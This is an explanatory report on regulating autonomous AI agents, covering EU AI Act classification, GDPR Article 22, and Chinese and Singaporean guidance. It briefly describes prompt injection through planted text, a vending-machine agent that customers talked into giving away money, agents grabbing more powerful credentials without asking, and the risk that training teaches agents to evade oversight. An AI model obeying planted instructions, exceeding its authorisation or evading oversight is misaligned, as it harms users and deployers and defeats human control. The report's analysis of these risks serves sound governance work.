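# Regulatory guidelines for deploying autonomous AI agents in high-stakes domains

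## What is an autonomous AI agent, and how can it be regulated?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions and choosing most of the steps itself. If a customer writes about a lost parcel, a chatbot explains the refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, pay the refund and email the customer without anyone directing the steps in between. Today's agents run on the large, general AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices and screen job applicants, and have begun to use them to direct robots.

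Regulators are interested in agents mainly because of this step from text to action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a harmful sentence, which a company can filter before anyone reads it, with a sent email or a cleared payment, which nobody can undo. Most of what agents do is fairly easy to reverse, so the paper goes too far in treating all their actions as irreversible, but it is right about the actions that matter most.

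There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also requires complex goals and limited human oversight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* suggests using "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several agents working together over long periods. The EU AI Act does not make "agent" a legal category, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an "AI system". The common ground is a system built on a general AI model that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human involvement.

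### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official advice from Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components of an agent, six of which are described here. In the refund agent, the *model* reads the customer's message and works out what to do next. The *instructions* set out the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour in plain language. *Memory* holds information from outside the current exchange, such as the same customer's last complaint. *Planning* is the model's ability to produce a series of steps for a task. *Tools* let the agent carry out those steps, and here they would be connections to the order database, the payment system and the mail server. *Protocols* are shared formats through which the model calls those tools or communicates with other agents.

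These parts work in a loop. The model picks a step and calls a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step, which may be to try again or change the plan.

The two remaining components are meant to keep the loop within set limits. *Controls* include access controls, which limit what the agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which check its behaviour before, during or after an action; and human approval, which a person must give before the agent acts. *Logs* record what the agent did, so that someone can reconstruct it later.

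An instruction and an access control can set the same limit, but only the access control enforces it. Suppose the refund agent's instructions forbid payments above $100. The model may misinterpret the rule or stop following it, and the payment tool will still accept a $5,000 payment. An access control on the tool would block that payment whatever the model does. IMDA advises companies to prefer hard limits like this one.

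### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's *action-space* is everything it can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its *autonomy* is how much it decides for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. The two are easy to confuse because both make an agent sound powerful.

IMDA uses the example of a software-engineering agent to separate action-space from autonomy. With a small action-space, the agent can look through a company's files but cannot change them or go online. If it has little autonomy, it sees the list of files and asks a person before opening any of them. If it has more, it searches the files and opens whatever might help it diagnose a fault. The worst outcome is nearly the same either way, because the agent cannot alter anything. With a wider action-space, the agent can browse the web and modify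 files, so a single careless approval can do lasting damage even if a person approves each step. Without those approvals, the agent writes code, tests it and deploys it on its own.

Autonomy and risk also vary separately in real use. Anthropic had its model Claude score almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from one to ten for risk and for autonomy. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The exact values deserve little weight because they are a model's estimates and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulations.

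It is hard to define the action-space of a *computer-use agent*, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser. It can click, scroll and type wherever a person could. To know what it can do, a company has to check which accounts and programs the computer can reach, because the list of tools gives almost no information.

### Three settings: web, computer and physical world

On the web, an agent perceives pages as text or screenshots. It acts by clicking and typing, as the web agents tested in *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did, or through direct software connections to a site. It can place orders, post messages and make payments. Nearly all of these actions change something that belongs to somebody else, so undoing a mistake depends on the shop, the bank or the recipient. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if the system running the agent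 cannot restore the earlier state alone. Sent emails and public posts are irreversible by this definition. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a middle category of "compensatable" actions, which a second action can offset, as when a cancellation follows a mistaken notice. It excludes completed financial settlements from this category.

On a computer, the agent perceives files, the output of commands and often the screen. It cannot see much of the machine's state, including background processes and file locks, so it may act on false assumptions. It can change documents, databases, programs and access rights, and many mistaken changes are easy to reverse from saved copies. However, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that some typed commands immediately erase files or whole database tables, without the request for confirmation that a graphical program would usually show.

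Even a saved copy does not guarantee a clean recovery. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: that there is a full record of the earlier state, that whoever restores it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. In the paper's experiments with text files, restoring the old copy reproduced the original exactly but erased whatever a colleague had written since. A more careful merge kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

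A physical agent perceives through cameras and other sensors, including those that measure the position of its own joints. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes how a general model can control a robot. The model interprets a request, such as fetching a red cup, and divides it into steps. Separate skills, often smaller trained models, handle grasping and walking, while a fast controller keeps the body stable. The model then has to check the result, because a grasping skill can report success while the robot's wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. A general model is also too slow for emergencies, so Grid Robotics adds a separate monitor that can stop or slow the robot when a person steps into its path. Such an agent can physically affect anything within its reach, including people. It can put a misplaced cup back, but it cannot undo breaking a cup or a person's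 wrist.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that software agents can call. They put 62% in the lowest of five classes, which covers read-only calls, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes anything sent to outsiders. The ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, 75 matched the draft ratings and 67 came out higher. Anthropic looked at actions agents had taken and judged only 0.8% irreversible. The two findings are reasonably compatible, since a tool can be available but seldom used, and nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, which involves long runs of file edits. Even at 0.8%, a million calls would include about 8,000 irreversible actions.

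### Four ways to do harm

Agents cause harm in four main ways:

- *Error*: the agent has the right goal and gets a step wrong, for instance by calling the wrong tool or booking the wrong date.
- *Misread goal*: the agent carries out competently something its user did not mean.
- *Manipulation by outsiders*: someone other than the user steers the agent, often by *prompt injection*, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions.
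- *Misuse*: the user gives the agent a harmful goal on purpose.

Prompt injection takes its name from an older attack, SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. General AI models have no equally reliable way to keep the two apart, because instructions and the material to be read both reach the model as text. An agent can therefore mistake a sentence hidden in a web page or an email for a command and use its tools to carry it out.

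Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small experiment in which an AI agent lost money through a mix of error and manipulation. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. The sums are trivial and the models are now old, but the experiment is still relevant because ordinary customers with no technical skill could persuade the agent to give away its employer's money.

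Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Li and colleagues gave 13 agents tasks on simulated websites, phones and robots, with no hostile party or malicious instructions. The best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks without breaking a safety condition, and in the worst case, 41% of tasks were completed but involved unsafe behaviour. These results suggest that completing a task and doing it safely are separate skills, but they are a poor guide to failure rates in December 2026 because the researchers built a hazard into every task and stronger models have since come out.

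How to prevent an agent from pursuing a harmful goal depends on where the goal comes from. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests agents that control robot arms, presenting each harmful goal both as a request from the user and as text planted by a third party. Teaching a model to refuse bad requests helps when the user makes the request. When a third party plants the text, the user is innocent, and the agent has to recognise that the instruction came from someone not entitled to give it.

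### What makes a domain high-stakes

The same mistake can be much more serious in one setting than in another. The difference depends mostly on how severe the harm would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it would affect, and whether those people chose to take the risk.

All four appear in EU law. Article 7 of the AI Act sets out what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The criteria include how intense the harm could be, whether it could affect many people, and whether those affected can realistically opt out. The Commission must also consider imbalances of power, for example where the person affected is vulnerable because of age or economic circumstances. Another criterion is whether outcomes are easily reversible, and outcomes that damage health, safety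 or fundamental rights do not count as such, whatever technical fix is available.

Choice is perhaps the least obvious of the four. An investor who entrusts savings to a trading agent has accepted some risk and can withdraw. A pedestrian in front of a self-driving lorry did not agree to the risk, and a patient may not know that their hospital uses an agent to order treatment.

An action's reversibility also doesn't determine its severity. Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action that someone can later correct may do serious harm in the meantime. For example, a bank can reopen an account that its agent wrongly froze, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

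### Who the rules bind, and with what instruments

Most agents involve four parties. For an agent that pays a hospital's invoices, the *model provider* makes the general AI model inside it, and the *system provider* builds the model, tools and instructions into a product and sells it. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to use under its own authority, and the clerk who sets it to work is the *user*. One company can hold several of these roles, and IMDA adds others, such as the firms that supply individual tools.

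The AI Act defines these roles slightly differently. In *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, "provider" covers makers of both models and systems, and "deployer" excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who has an agent book a family holiday is therefore only a user. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, regulators have to consider both the model and the system, which carry separate duties and often have separate owners.

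Regulators can influence these parties through five main instruments. A *law* is binding and can apply both before and after harm occurs. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The Act also provides for monitoring, incident reports and recalls once the system is on the market.

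A *technical standard* gives the engineering details of how to meet such requirements. It applies before harm occurs and is usually voluntary, though a provider that follows an official European standard under the Act is presumed to comply. Standards take time to write, and according to Nannini and colleagues, the main catalogues of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting round of the EU's AI cybersecurity standard.

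*Guidance* is official advice that is not binding by itself. It also applies before harm occurs, and governments can issue and revise it quickly, but a company can ignore it without penalty. Singapore's digital ministry announced the country's framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and by May IMDA had revised it after comments from more than 60 companies.

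A *licence* is permission that a person or company must hold before doing something, such as practising medicine or running a bank. The authority can refuse to grant it, or withdraw it after misconduct. *Embodied AI* (Perlo and Robey, 2025) calls for mandatory testing and certification, a related requirement, for AI systems that act in the physical world.

*Liability* makes whoever is legally responsible pay for the damage. It applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. It does not apply to harmless uses, which is an advantage over checks that every product must pass. It is weakest when money cannot repair the loss, or when the injured person cannot show which of the four parties caused it.

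Checks made before harm occurs have a weakness when the product is an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear bounds when it goes into use, that its level of risk stays fairly stable afterwards, and that roles are neatly divided. An agent can violate all three assumptions. If a deployer connects a payment tool to an agent that could previously only read invoices, the agent can take actions that the system provider did not assess, and the provider may never hear about the change.

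## When is an agent a high-risk system under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, an agent is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses that the Act lists, or if it is a safety-critical part of certain regulated products. Its autonomy and the range of actions it can take do not determine the classification. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a person approves every ranking, while an agent that can transfer all the money out of a company's bank account usually is not.

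The Act does not define an agent, which Nannini and colleagues believe was deliberate. Lawmakers defined an "AI system" by its functions so that the definition would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. The word "agentic" entered the Act only in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added a list of technologies that outside assessors can apply to cover. The list includes "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology but does not define it, and its inclusion does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

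The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) provide the most detailed official interpretation of the high-risk category. The Commission published them on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and held a consultation until 23 July. In early September, the Commission's AI Act help desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still listed them as a draft awaiting formal adoption, so details may change. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

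### Two routes into the category

Under Article 6(1), an agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. These laws cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things.

The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". An AI system that serves only convenience, automation or better performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that books a lift's maintenance visits would therefore not be a safety component, but one that decides when the lift's doors may open would be, even if its maker sold it as a way to shorten queues. The consequences of an agent's failure can thus outweigh its provider's stated purpose, which is unusual under the Act.

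The EU is to write requirements matching the Act's high-risk duties into the sector laws for cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. The Act's own duties do not bind the makers of these products directly.

Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk by their use. Annex III lists these uses under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk, because the annex covers only specific uses within each. The table shows whether some typical tasks count as high-risk. The recruitment and refund examples come from a survey of common agents by Nannini and colleagues. The others adapt examples that the European Commission gives for AI systems in general.

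| The agent's task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a job | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Answers customers and pays refunds | No | Annex III lists no such use |
| Scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring of people |
| Scores a company's creditworthiness | No | The listed use covers people only |
| Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes, if the road authority has "critical" status | It has a direct safety function |
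| Analyses traffic without changing any signals | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Watches a power grid's computer network for intruders | No | Annex III leaves out systems used only for cybersecurity |

In critical infrastructure, whether an agent is high-risk also depends on who uses it. The Commission counts a safety component as high-risk only if a member state has designated its user as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. A small water company without that status could use the same agent as a designated company without having to meet the high-risk requirements. A designated company does not have to disclose its status to its supplier, so the Commission suggests that the company can instead require a compliant system in its contract.

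### The exceptions, and why few agents fit them

A provider can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if the system does one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents into text
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
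- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. In its border control example, a system may scan visa files, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption once it labels a document "useful" or suggests what the official should do next. Recommending an outcome in a particular case doesn't count as preparatory work, even if a person makes the final decision. Agents are sold mainly on their ability to work out the next step, so few agents with a listed use will qualify for the exemption.

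Providers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing an agent into harmless parts. Suppose a recruitment agent has one module that converts CVs into text, another that scores them and a third that writes to the candidates. The conversion module might be exempt if someone sold it separately. But in its draft, the Commission treats linked components as one system when together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it explicitly includes agentic systems. Another paragraph of the draft, read literally, denies the exemption to every component of an agentic system, even one that has no influence on the decision. This may just be loose drafting, because the same paragraph refers readers to the wrong passage for an explanation.

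Human approval has almost no effect on whether an agent is classed as high-risk. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what a system is for. That involvement can help show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot make a recruitment agent low-risk by adding an "approve" button. Human oversight is one of the duties the Act imposes for high-risk systems.

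The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can overrule the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### General-purpose agents and the disclaimer

Many agents can do more than one kind of task. A computer-use agent sold for office work could also screen job applicants, mark exams or assess benefit claims, all uses the Act lists as high-risk. Whether the agent counts as high-risk therefore depends on how its provider describes it.

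Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This applies especially where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable, as they do for most computer-use agents. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The European Commission bases this on the Act's definition of *intended purpose*, which covers the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. For example, an agent is high-risk if its terms forbid use in hiring but the provider's website features a customer that used it to halve recruitment time.

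This closes a loophole, but classification still depends on how the provider describes the agent. A provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials can stay outside the category. The draft does not require the provider to block those uses technically, so the agent can still rank CVs for any customer who ignores the exclusion.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

If customers ignore the limit, the Act moves the provider's duties onto them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose, and so may take on a provider's obligations when the use is high-risk. On the Commission's reading, this applies only if the original provider has consistently ruled out that use. Otherwise, the Commission considers the original provider's system to have been high-risk from the start.

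Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of three things. The first is putting its own name or trademark on the system. The second is making a *substantial modification*, a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The third is changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that connects a general office agent to its job applications inbox and tells it to shortlist candidates has changed the agent's purpose in this way, possibly without realizing it. The firm must then carry out the risk management, documentation and assessment that the Act requires of a provider.

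Some dangerous changes to an agent fall outside Article 25. For example, adding a payment tool to an agent that reads invoices does not make anyone the provider of a high-risk system, because paying invoices is not a use the Act lists as high-risk.

The European Union rewrote part of Article 25 in the Omnibus to help these new providers. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. Suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will give, with an exception for free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine.

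However, the main duty to help does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion therefore protects the original provider both from the high-risk label and from having to help a customer who ignored the exclusion. The recruiting firm would have to document and test an agent whose maker has no duty to help it under that provision. It's reasonable not to make a company support a use it has forbidden, but this leaves the heaviest duties with the party that knows least about the agent, and many small firms will probably not realise they have these duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

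### The duties that agents strain most

Providers of high-risk systems have duties that include data quality, record-keeping and instructions for deployers. Three other duties are especially difficult to meet when the system is an agent: risk management (Article 9), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such an inventory is practical for an agent with six tools but much harder for a computer-use agent.

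An agent's behaviour can also drift after launch as it accumulates memory and adapts to feedback. Enough drift might amount to a substantial modification, which would call for a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This seems right, since a provider cannot vouch for a system without knowing how it has changed. The conclusion does not rule out agents whose changes the provider can follow, which is a good reason to keep detailed logs and fixed versions.

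Under Article 14, people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system. This is harder with an agent, which may take dozens of steps before anyone looks, than with a system that produces one recommendation and waits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach suits agents badly because they are meant to work largely without people. Article 14 is more flexible than this implies. It ties oversight measures to the risk, level of autonomy and context, so a provider could combine hard limits, alarms and a stop button without requiring approval at every step. Nannini and colleagues raise the more difficult problem that reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, may teach an agent to evade oversight.

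Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Accuracy is easy to measure when a system sorts images, because each image has a correct category, but there is no set of correct answers for running an office vending machine for a month. Consistency is also a poor measure, because an agent may book the same trip in two different ways and be right both times. Gardhouse and colleagues find all of the Act's performance measures ill-suited to agents, although they think robustness, the ability to keep working properly when conditions change, comes closest.

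Their objection is strongest for general-purpose agents. A recruitment agent, by contrast, has a defined job, and its provider can measure how often it rejects qualified people or contacts the wrong candidate. The Act does not prescribe a metric, so a provider could also report how often its agent finishes a task without an unsafe action, as Li and colleagues did in *BeSafe-Bench*. Until official standards settle which metrics to use, providers can also choose ones that make their products look good.

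The cybersecurity part of Article 15 fits agents better. It requires protection against inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, such as prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's access must therefore be enforced outside the model.

The standards that would turn these articles into engineering requirements are late. As of April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only the quality management standard had completed public consultation, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the rest in the last quarter of the year. The draft risk management standard does take agents into account, since it requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness.

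Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need a conformity assessment by an outside assessor. Providers of agents for other Annex III uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, assess their own products.

### The model inside the agent

The company that makes the underlying model has separate duties, whether or not any agent built on it is high-risk. It must document the model, give system providers the information they need to build on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

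A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it. Much of the EU's protection against people who give agents harmful goals therefore depends on this voluntary code, although the duties behind it also bind companies that don't sign. Signing doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

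Duties on model providers can address only some of an agent's risks. A provider can train its model to refuse to steal passwords, but it does not know which bank accounts or databases a deployer will later connect to the model.

### Decisions without a human: GDPR Article 22

Using an agent for some decisions may be unlawful even if the agent is not high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally count as such a decision.

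There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A company could not let an agent reject applicants by email without giving them a way to reach a human.

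An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the last step to a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score could be a "decision" if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when one agent scores people and another agent, or a clerk with little time to review the score, acts on it.

A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a human reviewer has the authority to change it and really considers the case. Such a review would not change a recruitment agent's high-risk status under the AI Act.

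### Which duties apply, and when

The Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Many guides still give the original date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed the duties through the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The delay covers Articles 9, 14, 15 and 25. As of December 2026, no agent has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

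Other parts of the Act already apply. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for model providers in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty covers the refund agent and most other agents that talk to customers. GDPR Article 22 has applied since 2018.

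Systems on the market before the new dates are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling a single unit in time exempts every later unit of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for years, but most agents will probably lose the exemption quickly because their providers keep replacing the underlying model. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new model is a significant design change, but it very likely is.

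### Does the Act need rules written for agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues think policymakers must change course soon. Besides their doubts about accuracy and oversight, they argue that regulators check AI systems only intermittently, that enforcement is split between too many bodies, and that governments lack the money and expertise to supervise agents.

Providers' duties continue after launch, but the complaint about intermittent checks is partly right because the regulator does not monitor systems continuously and will mostly rely on what providers report. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after launch is not due until September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

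The Omnibus made enforcement somewhat less fragmented. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now alone supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. National authorities still supervise systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and parts of finance and law enforcement, as well as most systems built on another company's model. If a model maker and a start-up sell similar recruitment agents based on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model maker's agent and a national authority supervises the start-up's. The firms that use either agent usually answer to national authorities. If an incident involves the model, the product and a customer's settings, it could easily happen that none of these bodies takes responsibility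 for it.

The critics' point about resources has the best support, because the EU has effectively conceded it. Its official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

The case for technology-neutral law, with no separate legal category for agents, is strong wherever the Act already lists the use as high-risk. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether an agent or an older ranking program made the mistake. A special rule for agents would give companies a reason to argue that their product isn't an agent, and there is no agreed definition to settle such arguments. More money and better coordination would help with every kind of AI system.

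The neutral approach is weaker for agents whose danger comes from their actions. Nannini and colleagues, who defend this approach, argue that an agent's legal position depends on its domain, the kind of external actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Annex III mostly reflects the domain and the rights affected. An agent with permission to move millions of euros or delete a company's records may match no listed use, however irreversible its actions are. Lawmakers could fill this gap by listing dangerous actions alongside sensitive uses, without mentioning agents. The Commission must review Annex III every year, but it can add uses on its own authority only within the eight existing areas, so this change would probably need new legislation.

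## How do China, Singapore and the United States guide the use of agents?

China and Singapore have each published a policy specifically on agents, and the United States is preparing technical standards for them. Almost all of this is guidance. The clearest exception is a Chinese notice from November 2026 on phones and similar devices with a preinstalled agent, because makers need a licence to connect these devices to the network. Some of the guidance also addresses matters that the EU AI Act mostly leaves out. In particular, Singapore's framework ties an agent's risk to what it can do and whether its actions can be undone, as well as to the field it works in.

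### China: decisions for the user and decisions for the agent

China issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents on 8 May 2026. The Opinions came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, a definition that covers robots as well as software.

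The Opinions sort an agent's decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The Opinions do not assign any particular action to a class, but a hypothetical office agent might sort invoices alone, pay them only with authorisation, and leave the user to sign new supplier contracts. Geopolitechs points out that regulators will have to settle whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans.

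In every class, users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over its autonomous decisions. Overruling an agent does little good once it has sent a payment that the recipient won't return, so regulators would have to keep irreversible actions out of the autonomous class to make the final say effective.

An agent must also stay within what its user has authorised. This rule addresses a known failure, in which agents find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user. 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a reprinted news article, reports a Chinese research institute's warning about such agents, which can delete data without leaving any record of approval.

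### China's two tiers

The Opinions divide uses of agents into two tiers, based on the setting and the possible impact. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide where companies may use agents, and can then apply measures such as filing (registering the agent with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, companies assess their own compliance and report information, and platforms and industry bodies set most of the rules.

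The boundary between the tiers is vague. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, although Geopolitechs reasonably expects them to include finance, healthcare, transport, energy and the courts. Treating office work as low-risk also leaves a gap for agents that can move large sums, as the EU's list of high-risk uses does. Chinese regulators have more room to correct this than the European Commission, because their criteria include possible impact and the Opinions do not confine them to a fixed list of uses.

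The three bodies also support mandatory standards in fields including healthcare, transport, media and public security. Mandatory standards have legal force in China, so they are the most direct route from the Opinions to binding technical rules. The Opinions do not list finance or energy among these fields, even though they promote agents for detecting risks in credit approval and for dispatching electricity.

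Another plan is to explore registration platforms for agents. Each entry would declare what the agent can do, and people could look up its developer, deployment and compliance certificates. This could give regulators a useful record of an agent's action-space, but only if somebody updates the entry whenever a deployer connects a new tool.

### Do the Opinions bind anyone?

Chinese authorities published the Interim Measures on human-like AI services separately from the Opinions, on 10 April, with effect from 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Some reports treat the Opinions as enforceable law. Forkast, a news site, reported that both documents were binding regulations that came into force on 15 July, apparently applying the date of the Measures to both.

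The Opinions have no effective date and no penalty clause. Many provisions direct officials to study, explore, encourage or support something, and the filing, testing and recall measures rely on other laws and standards. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a state news agency report published on the government's website, calls them "implementation guidelines".

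In an official Q&A translated by Geopolitechs, a CAC official describes safety, reliability and trustworthiness as baseline requirements for the industry. This is the best evidence that the guidance is binding, but a requirement this broad, with no test or sanction attached, is really a policy aim. The official also said that the ministries would next improve "supporting policies". The nearest thing to a sanction is a plan for voluntary credit ratings of companies, with "lawful disciplinary actions" for offences such as false advertising and hiding defects, but here too the power to punish has to come from another law.

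The Opinions therefore do not bind companies by themselves. But they direct the officials who will decide which medical uses to allow, so a hospital supplier would be unwise to ignore the Opinions.

Those officials are also supposed to get agents into use quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites a national target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for agents, smart devices and similar applications. The Opinions list 19 uses to promote. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. Geopolitechs describes the general approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Officials with an adoption target have a reason to keep the sensitive tier small,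 so the rules that follow the Opinions will be a better guide to how strict China is.

### China's later rules, from guidance to device licences

On 1 July 2026, China's national committee for information security standards, TC260, issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents. It had consulted on them for two weeks in the spring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover each stage from assessment to suspension and call for a security assessment before an agent goes into use. TC260's guidelines are normally advisory, but these are addressed to deployers, who control an agent's tools and permissions.

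MIIT went further on 6 November with a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices that come with an agent installed. China already tests such devices before licensing them for use on its networks, and the ministry has now added agents to those tests. 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a business newspaper's summary, lists the main duties. The manufacturer must show that the agent works properly with the device under the relevant standards, and the device must be assessed for fraud risks. The device must also keep matching the version that the ministry licensed. After a major change, the manufacturer must inform the ministry and have the device tested again.

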